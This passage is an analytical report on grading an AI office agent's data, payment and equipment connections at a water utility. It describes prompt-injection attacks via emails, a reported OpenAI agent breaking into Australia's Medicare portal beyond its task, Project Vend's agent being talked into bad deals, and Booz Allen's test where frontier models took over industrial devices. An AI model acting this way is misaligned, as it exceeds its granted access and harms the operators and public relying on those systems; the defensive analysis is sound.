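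The utility's 30 reading connections provide all three parts of the trifecta without any of the other ten connections. Six return customers' data. Eight bring in text from outside websites, and the requests to those websites send text out. The separate "Reader" agent that the six national cyber agencies suggest would therefore not protect against data theft if it had all 30.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also lists three properties: an agent can [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in a session, which lasts until the model restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to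 an attacker. The developer can block the attack by accepting mail only from trusted senders, by keeping private data away from the assistant, or by having a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent.

Here is how the two tests treat five possible versions of the office agent:

| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read outside email and billing records, with no way to send or change anything | No warning | Allowed |
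| Read billing records and email customers, with no outside text coming in | No warning | Allowed |
| Search the web, with no private data or logins | No warning | Allowed |
| Read outside email and billing records, and edit the records but send nothing out | No warning | Needs supervision |
| Read outside email and billing records, and send email outside | Warning | Needs supervision |

The tests give different results for the agent that can edit billing records but cannot send anything out. The trifecta does not apply because no data can leave, yet a hostile email could lead the agent to cancel someone's debt. Willison welcomed Meta's rule for covering such cases. Writing as simonw in the Hacker News discussion of his post, he said he had since added the objection that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm together even without private data. Meta's diagram had marked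 that pair as safe. For example, if the utility's agent read outside email and could post notices on the public website, a stranger could use it to announce a false outage. If the website counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties, so the result depends on how broadly the developer interprets "sensitive".

Bell and LaPadula's rules would forbid the agent that reads billing records and emails customers, but both of the newer tests allow it. A stranger can't steer this agent because it takes in no outside text, but it could still send one customer's bill to another. Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the risks its rule does not address, and describes the rule as a supplement to giving an agent the least access it needs.

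Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate outside before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text the agent read while browsing is still in the model's context.

### Whether observation has zero impact

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score observation-only systems zero in every environment of their efficacy matrix, reasoning that such systems cannot exert direct causal influence. There is a reasonable case for this. Reading a tank's level does not change it, and if everyone ignored the reading, nothing else would change. A low score also spares harmless systems from checks that make sense for pump controllers, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly want to avoid burdening low-impact systems.

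But people usually give an agent read access because somebody will act on what it reports. Suppose the office agent wrongly reports that a tank is full. An operator with no reason to doubt the report stops the pump, and some streets lose pressure. If control software used the agent's figure automatically, nobody would have the chance to question it. The agent could also harm customers by passing a list of their medical exemptions to a stranger, even though this wouldn't change the database.

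Elsewhere in the matrix, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence through other people, since an agent with any impact in a mediated environment scores at least E.2. An agent that reports tank levels to an operator seems to meet that condition. They also hold that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent. A system could therefore score zero only if it reported to nobody, and then it would not be an agent by their definition.

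If a connection only reads a system and has no side effects, it is fair to score its direct effect on that system as zero. But that score understates the agent's power if people or machines act on its reports.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it broke into the Medicare portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia.

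OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The model had also used an interface meant for looking up statistics to make a record change, creating a small test file on the server and reading it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The non-public health statistics the model copied were aggregated, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The files and settings may have been more sensitive, since they could help an intruder understand how the server works.

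Infobae reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 53 days after it happened, while reviewing the activity of models in training. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message during a daily inbox check the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why, as Cyprus Mail reported.

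OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government permanently shut down the portal and began moving its public data to another site, as 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for compulsory reporting of such incidents, a new regulator and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent them. Albanese called the hack minor, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

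The information was probably worth little, and most of the consequences came from the discovery that an agent had been able to get it. The trifecta and the Rule of Two were also not designed for this case. They are meant to stop outsiders from steering an agent, and Information Age's account mentions no planted instructions. The agent broke in at one place after failing to get the data at another.

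### Checks for the 30 reading connections

The utility can start by limiting the data the agent can read. Its six customer connections could return one account at a time, using an account number the user supplies, and leave out medical exemptions. If the agent needs to know how old an account is, the opening year is usually enough. With 80 accounts to a street spread over ten years, each customer would share a street and year with about eight others, and almost nobody would have a unique combination. The eleven equipment connections can show whether a pump is running without listing the buildings it supplies. Someone should also search the five document stores for passwords and settings files and remove them.

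The outbound paths to close are mainly the eight outside websites. The utility could give these to a separate agent with no private data or logins, and leave the other 22 connections with an agent that has no route to the internet. An employee can pass a part number from one agent to the other. For the supplier's catalogue, it is simpler to download a copy every night and let the agent search that. If an agent with private data must use the web, the utility can adopt a control that Meta suggests for a travel assistant, which lets the agent open addresses that trusted sources have returned but not addresses it has composed itself. The program that displays the agent's replies should not load outside images or show clickable links to unknown sites, since both can carry data out.

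The utility should also log how many records each connection returns and how much text each request sends out, on a machine where the agent cannot edit the log. If the agent normally looks up 200 customers a day, the utility could set an alert at 400 and a hard stop at 1,000. Copying all 20,000 accounts would then take 20 days, which gives staff time to react if someone sees the alert the same day. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to notify the state government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. A volume limit does not prevent harm from the exposure of a single record, such as one password or one medical exemption, so the agent should have no access to such records.

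## Judging the power to make binding transactions

Three of the connections in the water utility's register can commit money. The agent can order parts through the buyer's account, book contractors, and pay existing payees through a browser logged in to the bank. The cost of misusing one of them depends on whether the law holds the utility to the transaction, whether anyone can still reverse the payment, and how much the agent can spend before somebody notices.

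### When a program's action binds its owner

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, two programs can form a contract with each other even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, for instance when a customer clicks a button that she knows will complete a purchase. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one enacted version of the central rule. The Act is a US model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, each expressing somebody's will, so without the Act one could argue that no contract exists when an agent accepts a price at 3 a.m. and nobody at the utility knows about it.

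The Act treats a program as the tool of whoever uses it. If a company's stock system orders bearings when they run low, the order is the company's, just as if a clerk had typed it. The drafters were mainly thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. They expected that later programs might learn from experience, and left courts room to interpret the definition to fit them. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Act as suggesting that purchases by today's AI agents can be valid too.

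The Act's rule for errors mostly helps people who deal with machines. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 10 on a supplier's automated site can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A company whose software agent orders 1,000 by mistake can't use that rule and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. It is better protected if it has agreed a checking procedure with the supplier, such as a confirmation call for large orders. If the company follows the procedure and the supplier doesn't, the company can avoid being bound by an error that the call would have caught.

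Other countries can adopt the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on international trade law approved in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no legal force until a state enacts it. The law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which include most agents built on language models. Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't need to have known about the particular action, and cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

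Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a supplier normally sells the utility 40 bearings a year. If the agent orders 4,000, the supplier should probably have realised that something was wrong, but an order for 60 would give it no reason for suspicion, and the utility would have to pay.

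Attribution determines whose action a transaction was, which is usually the first step in deciding who bears the loss. The Model Law leaves the user free to claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the user's contract with that company may rule this out. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new commercial terms from a large AI provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under terms like those, the utility could owe its supplier for the extra bearings and be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

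### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can cost its owner money even if it has no power to spend it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

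In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This is a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a breach of contract. The claimant had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all of these. It did not find that the chatbot had formed a contract or changed the fare. Air Canada had denied liability for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

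The chatbot's reply was only a record change, but it became expensive because a customer relied on it. If such reliance were enough to make a connection transacting, almost every tool that can send a message would qualify, and the grade would no longer distinguish a chatbot from a bank login. The grade is better left unchanged, with a note in the register that customers may rely on what the connection tells them.

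That note is important because a spending limit doesn't contain this kind of loss. If the chatbot had given the same answer to 10,000 passengers with similar losses, their claims would have come to about $6.5 million. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary negligence law. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), UK regulators similarly hold that existing consumer law applies to AI products and that businesses are responsible for their agents' actions. The utility's own agent can't email outsiders, but a chatbot that explained tariffs to the utility's customers would create the same risk.

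### From authorisation to finality

An order can bind the utility before any money moves, and the payment then goes through several stages. Suppose the agent buys a £400 bearing with the company's card. At *authorisation*, the bank that issued the card checks the account and sets £400 aside. At *clearing*, usually within a day or so, the banks exchange the details through the card network and work out what each owes. At *settlement*, they transfer the money between them. A payment reaches *finality* when the sender can no longer reverse it.

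Settlement and finality can be months apart or practically simultaneous, depending on the method:

| Method | When the money usually arrives | How the sender can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Within a few days | Dispute through the card issuer, often for up to 120 days, over fraud or goods that are missing or faulty |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | Same day to two working days | Reversal within five banking days for a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong payee, if the money is still there |
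| UK Faster Payments | Usually seconds | The sender's bank can only ask for it back, apart from refunds for some fraud victims |
| Wire (Fedwire in the US, CHAPS in the UK) | Same day, often minutes | Final on settlement, so a return normally needs the recipient's agreement |
| Cryptocurrency | Seconds to about an hour | Only if the recipient sends it back, though some issuers can freeze their coins |

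The UK's compulsory refunds for payment fraud cover up to £85,000, but only for consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a water utility would not qualify.

The reason for a dispute also affects whether the utility gets its money back. A card issuer will usually help if the bearing never arrives or the seller was a fraud. It is less likely to help if the agent ordered the wrong size and the supplier delivered what was ordered. The utility then depends on the supplier's returns policy, as it would if a human buyer had made the mistake.

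### How payment schemes record consent

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that payment systems are designed for a person who decides to buy at the moment of payment. Several new schemes are meant to provide other evidence of that decision, or to fit an agent into existing payment systems.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a scheme of the second kind on 13 November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and initially for Pro subscribers in the US. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the steps in a purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The wallet records what the user approved. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry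 date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. The user keeps the card's existing dispute rights. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance within limits on amount, category or time, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* notes that these controls are not in the first release. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button" and expects the requirement to disappear.

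Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases made when the user is absent. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The cryptographic signature lets a merchant or bank check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, limits purchases with a token that works for only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. Wagman notes that OpenAI's earlier checkout inside ChatGPT, which this protocol supported, was shelved by the company in 2026.

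The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced the x402 protocol, which lets a server charge an agent for a page or some data. When the agent makes a request, the server can reply with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent's software signs a payment, typically in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request. A GET request, which the HTTP standard defines as safe, can therefore end in a payment. If the utility gave its agent a funded wallet, some connections listed as reading would also be able to make transactions. The agent could spend no more than the wallet's balance, but the utility would have no card issuer to handle a dispute.

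It is hard to tell how much money agents spend. OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but that figure counts chatbot users, not purchases, and only a small fraction of them can use the wallet. Stein found growth in public payment servers, but that measures the supply of tools rather than spending. Consumers seem wary. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives a higher figure from a looser question, with 23% of US consumers trusting AI to handle payments.

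Proof of consent also leaves some disputes unsettled. In Wagman's example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. A signed mandate would show that the user authorised the spending, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, but the mandate can't show that the agent understood what the family wanted. The loss could fall on the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and no rule currently determines which. Wagman suggests settling this in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology bear certain fraud losses.

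Banks have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) observes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The Legal Context Protocol fills part of this gap by recording the terms a merchant offered and the terms the agent accepted. It also halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The record of terms would help the holidaymaker only if her instructions were specific, such as "nothing non-refundable without asking me".

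Companies face the same problem with their own staff and systems. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* imagines that someone alters the instructions given to a company's purchasing agent before a payment goes out, and asks who could then show what the company had approved. It advises companies to check whether their approval thresholds, audit trails and division of duties still work when software starts the payment.

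### Clark and Wilson's rules for commercial systems

Bookkeepers divided such duties long before computers existed. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned those practices into rules for software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They were responding to military models such as Bell and LaPadula's, which protect secrecy but not accuracy. They argued that businesses are usually more concerned with preventing fraud and error.

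Their first principle is the *well-formed transaction*. People change important data only through approved procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a £400 payment must be recorded both as a £400 reduction in cash and as a matching £400 entry in another account. If *V* is the set of all valid states of the books, a procedure *T* is well-formed if *T*(*s*) is in *V* whenever *s* is in *V*. If the books start out valid, they remain valid after any sequence of such procedures.

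The second is *separation of duty*. One employee orders a pump, another records its arrival, and a third pays after checking that the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. The company would pay for a pump that never came only if at least two of them colluded or made matching mistakes.

A computer enforces both principles through a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data. The utility's list might include these:

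| User | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent | Raise an order | Order book |
| Storekeeper | Confirm delivery | Stock records |
| Finance clerk | Release a payment | Payment ledger |

Whoever maintains the list must not be able to run the procedures on it. Every procedure writes to a log that nobody can alter. Information from outside enters the protected data only after an approved procedure has checked and accepted it. A telephone call to confirm a supplier's new bank details would be one such check.

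The utility's current setup breaks the separation rule. The agent can book a contractor through one connection and pay the same contractor through the browser, since regular contractors are existing payees. Even when both actions are within their limits, one agent has created a debt and paid it without anyone confirming that the work was done. Removing the bank login would fix this. Splitting booking and payment between two copies of the agent would help less, because if one copy accepts a false invoice, the other could well accept it too.

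Clark and Wilson's rules can't detect a bad decision, though. An order for the wrong pump can comply with every procedure and leave the books balanced.

### Knight Capital and the Bangladesh Bank theft

Two well-documented losses show what can happen when software or stolen credentials send valid instructions at scale. Neither involved an AI agent.

Knight Capital was a US firm that traded shares for retail brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes how, before trading on 1 August 2012, a technician installing new code on its eight order-routing servers missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an obsolete function. On the missed server, the setting still activated that function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system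 made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The loss was about $10 million a minute but only around $115 a trade, so a cap on the size of each order would have made little difference, though a cap on the total could have helped. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, its systems had also sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of the stocks, and Knight had to honour the rest.

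In February 2016 thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They sent 35 orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The New York Fed carried out five of them, for $101 million. An intermediary bank queried a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka because "foundation" was misspelled in the recipient's name, which saved that money. The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila. Much of it passed through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time. The Bangladeshi central bank's request to stop the payments arrived during a public holiday in the Philippines, and the authorities recovered only about $15 million in the following months.

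The New York Fed held the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, for review, and they didn't go through. This was partly luck, because the Manila branch's address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The messages had passed the network's identity checks because the credentials were genuine, but other institutions saved most of the money by looking at the payments themselves. A limit or a review at the utility's bank has the same advantage, because someone who takes over the agent doesn't automatically control the bank.

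### Trials with real budgets

For *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers over chat. Over about a month, the value of the business fell from around $1,000 to under $800. The agent bought tungsten cubes at customers' request and sold them for less than they cost. It let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

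Almost all of these were poor commercial decisions that a payment system would have accepted without question. The starting budget kept the loss small.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better tools and more shops, the business mostly made a profit. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it committed to anything. This resembles Clark and Wilson's well-formed transaction. Adding a second agent as a manager was less successful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, which supports the worry about using one copy of a model to check another. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop in their newsroom. They used persuasion and forged company documents to get almost everything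 for free, and left the shop more than $1,000 in debt.

These trials involved small sums and models less capable than today's, so they are poor evidence of how often a current agent would overspend. They are better evidence that people will try to talk a purchasing agent into bad deals, and that a firm budget limits spending even when they succeed.

### Calculating the exposure

A rough estimate of how much a transacting connection could lose is:

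exposure = cap per order × orders per hour × hours undetected × share not recoverable

Contractors accept bookings of up to £2,000 each from the utility's agent. Suppose the agent goes wrong just after a morning check and makes 30 bookings an hour, and nobody notices for five hours. If the utility can recover nothing, the exposure is £2,000 × 30 × 5 × 1 = £300,000. If the booking system caps bookings at £10,000 a day, the exposure falls to £10,000, almost regardless of how fast the agent makes them. If the five hours ran past midnight, the exposure would be £20,000, because two daily limits would apply.

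The parts supplier lets the agent spend up to £20,000 an order, but a manager must approve each one. If the manager approves eight orders of that size an hour for five hours without reading them, the agent will have spent £800,000. If the supplier then takes the parts back for a 15% restocking fee, the utility loses £120,000. A manager who read the orders and stopped three-quarters of the bad ones by value would reduce that loss to £30,000.

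The bank limits the browser's payments to £5,000 a day. If the agent starts making mistaken payments on a Friday and the finance office discovers them at the end of Monday, they total at most £20,000. The agent can pay only existing payees, most of whom would presumably return an overpayment or deduct it from the next invoice, so suppose that a tenth is lost.

| Connection | Most the agent could spend before anyone notices | Share not recoverable | Exposure |
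|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor bookings, no daily limit | £300,000 | 100% | £300,000 |
| Contractor bookings, £10,000 a day | £10,000 | 100% | £10,000 |
| Parts supplier, approvals unread | £800,000 | 15% | £120,000 |
| Browser with bank login | £20,000 | 10% | £2,000 |

The bank login has the lowest exposure of the three, even though it looks the most dangerous, because the bank limits both the amount and the recipients. If the agent could add new payees, it could send the money to a stranger by a method that is final within seconds, and the whole £20,000 might be lost.

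The unrecoverable share is usually the least certain of the four inputs, so it is sensible to calculate the exposure with a share of 100% first. On that basis, the exposure at the parts supplier is £800,000, far more than at the other two. The utility could ask the supplier to accept no more than three orders a day from the agent's account. That would limit the agent's spending to £60,000 a day, and the loss after restocking fees to £9,000, even if the manager never read the orders.

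The formula leaves out the further effects of the purchase. A mistaken £2,000 booking could send a contractor to dig up the wrong street, and the repairs might cost many times that amount.

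## Judging control of physical equipment

Two connections in the water utility's register, the equipment gateway and the shared calendar that holds the pump schedule, can move machinery. An agent can easily send a command through either. The harm a command does depends on how the equipment responds and how long staff have to step in.

### A control loop with one pump and one tank

Suppose a pump fills a tank that supplies part of a town. A *sensor* measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. An engineer has given the controller two *target values*, 3.0 metres and 4.0 metres. The controller sends the pump's motor a *command* to start when the level falls to 3.0 metres and to stop when it reaches 4.0 metres. The level changes, the sensor reports the new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. It runs day and night, and the control-room staff mostly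 just watch.

An *interlock* blocks or overrides commands that would take equipment outside safe limits. In this tank, a float switch at 4.5 metres cuts the power to the motor. Its wire runs straight to the motor's supply, so the switch works even if the controller has failed or has the wrong target.

How fast the level changes depends on the flows and the tank's floor area:

rate of change of level = (flow in − flow out) ÷ floor area

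Say the floor area is 100 square metres, the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour and the pump delivers 100. The level rises by (100 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.6 metres an hour with the pump on and falls by 0.4 metres an hour with it off.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5.0 m | The tank overflows |
| 4.5 m | The float switch cuts the motor's power |
| 4.3 m | The high-level alarm sounds |
| 4.0 m | The controller stops the pump |
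| 3.0 m | The controller starts the pump |
| 2.0 m | The low-level alarm sounds |
| 0 m | The tank is empty |

An agent could interfere with this loop by commanding the motor, changing a target or falsifying the reading. A wrong target can do more harm than a single wrong command, because the controller keeps acting on it until somebody corrects it.

### Seeing the process, changing the display and changing the process

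An agent that can only see the level has a reading connection, but its readings can still help someone do damage later. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* summarises a 2026 review by Dragos, an industrial security company. During 2025, several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops. They collected configuration and alarm files to work out where commands originate and where they have physical effects. With such a map, an attacker doesn't have to guess how a process behaves. One group scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July, though Dragos found no evidence that it broke into any of them.

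Other attackers have changed what operators see without changing the physical process. *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026), a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT, describes breaches of the gauges that monitor fuel tanks at US petrol stations. The attackers made the displays show the wrong fuel levels, and officials said no physical damage followed. A false display can still be costly. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), a joint advisory from US agencies reported attackers manipulating data on industrial control interfaces, with disruption and financial loss in several cases.

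The grade of a connection that can falsify a reading depends on where the false reading goes. If it goes only to the control-room screen, the controller still receives the true level and starts the pump at 3.0 metres. That connection makes a record change, because the operator can check the tank before acting. If the false reading goes to the controller, the connection is actuating, because a controller that keeps receiving a reading of 4.1 metres will leave the pump off until the tank runs dry.

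A false display is more serious when somebody is also changing the process, because the operators who would normally notice the change have no reason to look for it. The register should therefore mark any connection that can alter a station's display if another connection can send commands to the same station.

Attackers have also changed processes. In 2025 they breached water treatment facilities in five Polish towns and in some cases altered equipment settings, which Poland's internal security agency called a direct risk to the water supply. Kaspersky ICS CERT also mentions a cyber incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline.

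### Why an accepted command may have no serious effect

If the office agent tells a pump to stop, the gateway may reply that it has accepted the command. This confirms that the message arrived, but the pump may keep running. Many pumps have a panel switch with positions such as "hand", "off" and "auto", and in "hand" only a person at the panel can start or stop the motor. An engineer testing a connection's grade on a workbench should therefore watch the controller's output rather than rely on the reply.

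Interlocks stop many of the commands that do get through. Suppose the agent means to enter a stop level of 4.0 metres but enters 40. The water never reaches 40 metres, so the controller leaves the pump running. After 50 minutes at 0.6 metres an hour, the water reaches the float switch and the motor stops. Sweden's civil defence minister said that built-in protection also stopped hackers who attacked the systems controlling physical operations at a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025.

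But interlocks usually protect equipment by stopping it, and stopping may itself cause harm. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over the high-speed railway's radio system. Four trains braked automatically and stood still for 48 minutes, delaying their passengers. An interlock that exists only in the controller's program has another weakness, since anyone who can change the program can remove it, whereas removing the tank's float switch requires physical access.

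Large volumes of water also respond slowly, which gives people time to act. A rough way to judge how much time they have is:

margin = time until harm − time until someone notices − time to take over

If an engineer needs an hour to reach the station and run the pump by hand, four events at the tank compare as follows:

| Event | Time until harm | Time until someone notices | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
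| Pump stopped with the tank at 4.0 m | 10 hours (tank empty) | 5 hours (low-level alarm) | 4 hours |
| The same, with the alarm silenced | 10 hours (tank empty) | 10 hours (customers call) | −1 hour |
| Stop level set to 40 m, float switch broken | 1 hour 40 minutes (overflow) | 30 minutes (high-level alarm) | 10 minutes |
| Main valve closes too fast | Seconds (pressure surge) | Seconds | About −1 hour |

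When the margin is negative, the engineer arrives after the damage, so only an automatic protection can prevent it. For the fast valve, that protection has to be a limit on closing speed, because moving water has momentum and stopping it abruptly can cause a surge strong enough to burst a pipe.

The silenced alarm matters for this utility because its office agent marks one station's alarms as acknowledged whenever it fetches them. If that station has a tank like this one, a routine lookup could silence the alarm and let the four-hour margin pass without a response.

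Manual operation is the last resort, and it works much better at some plants than at others. In March 2026, staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on the server that ran its SCADA system. They ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours while they prepared a replacement, and the city said the water system stayed safe and operational throughout. The Australian producer Mackay Sugar had more trouble after a cyberattack in June 2026. Two days after it disclosed the attack, it had managed only limited manual operation at one mill, processing cane that farmers had already cut. It took more than two weeks to get all three mills running.

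### Process knowledge as a barrier

A person who can send commands to a plant may not know which ones would damage it. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes two cases from Israel that show how much attackers differ in this knowledge.

At a food factory, an intruder overrode the automatic control of valves in the refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and refrigerant escaped into the air. The intruder also changed the central controller's credentials, so the operators could not manage the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to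 a group directed by the Iranian state.

Help Net Security points out that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years. Knowing which valve positions would destroy the compressors took rare skill. Kaspersky's researchers were surprised by how well the attackers understood modern refrigeration and the weak points in its safety design.

The other case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli desalination and water treatment plants. The security company Darktrace found that a logic error in the malware's target check makes it delete itself before reaching its payload, the part meant to do the damage. The payload was also unfinished. Darktrace judged that an activated version could have done real damage by raising chlorine, flow and pressure, but the function for this only added a block of text to a configuration file.

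Help Net Security puts the whole difference between the two outcomes down to knowledge of the machinery, which goes too far. ZionSiphon failed because of an ordinary programming mistake, and its authors evidently knew that chlorine and pressure matter in a water plant. The food factory is better evidence on its own, because the intruder needed to know refrigeration to turn access into destroyed compressors. (A few attackers know far more, such as the authors of fast16, a program from 2005 that corrupted engineers' simulations of explosions.)

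Ignorance of the equipment protects much less against accidents than against sabotage. Not knowing which valve position is dangerous forces a saboteur to guess, but it also leaves a well-meaning agent with no reason to avoid that position. Most mistaken commands will probably do little harm, but an agent that sends commands all day has many more chances than a technician to send a harmful one.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

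Language models may be able to supply some of the knowledge attackers lack. The US consulting firm Booz Allen had frontier models attack an isolated testbed in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The testbed simulated a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices arranged in the layered network zones of a working factory. The devices included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm.

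Booz Allen told the models where the networks began and ended but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. A physical effect would have taken longer, because the rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened.

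The models also identified the purpose of some of the equipment. One classified a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, as critical to safety. Another finding was a single SCADA gateway with open sessions to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could command all 14 devices while falsifying the operators' screens. The utility's equipment gateway similarly concentrates control of its 12 controllers in one place.

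Firewalls, separation between network zones and security software on individual machines slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often got past these obstacles by changing approach. They relied mostly on the devices' normal functions and on default passwords, so a skilled engineer could have done the same things, though more slowly.

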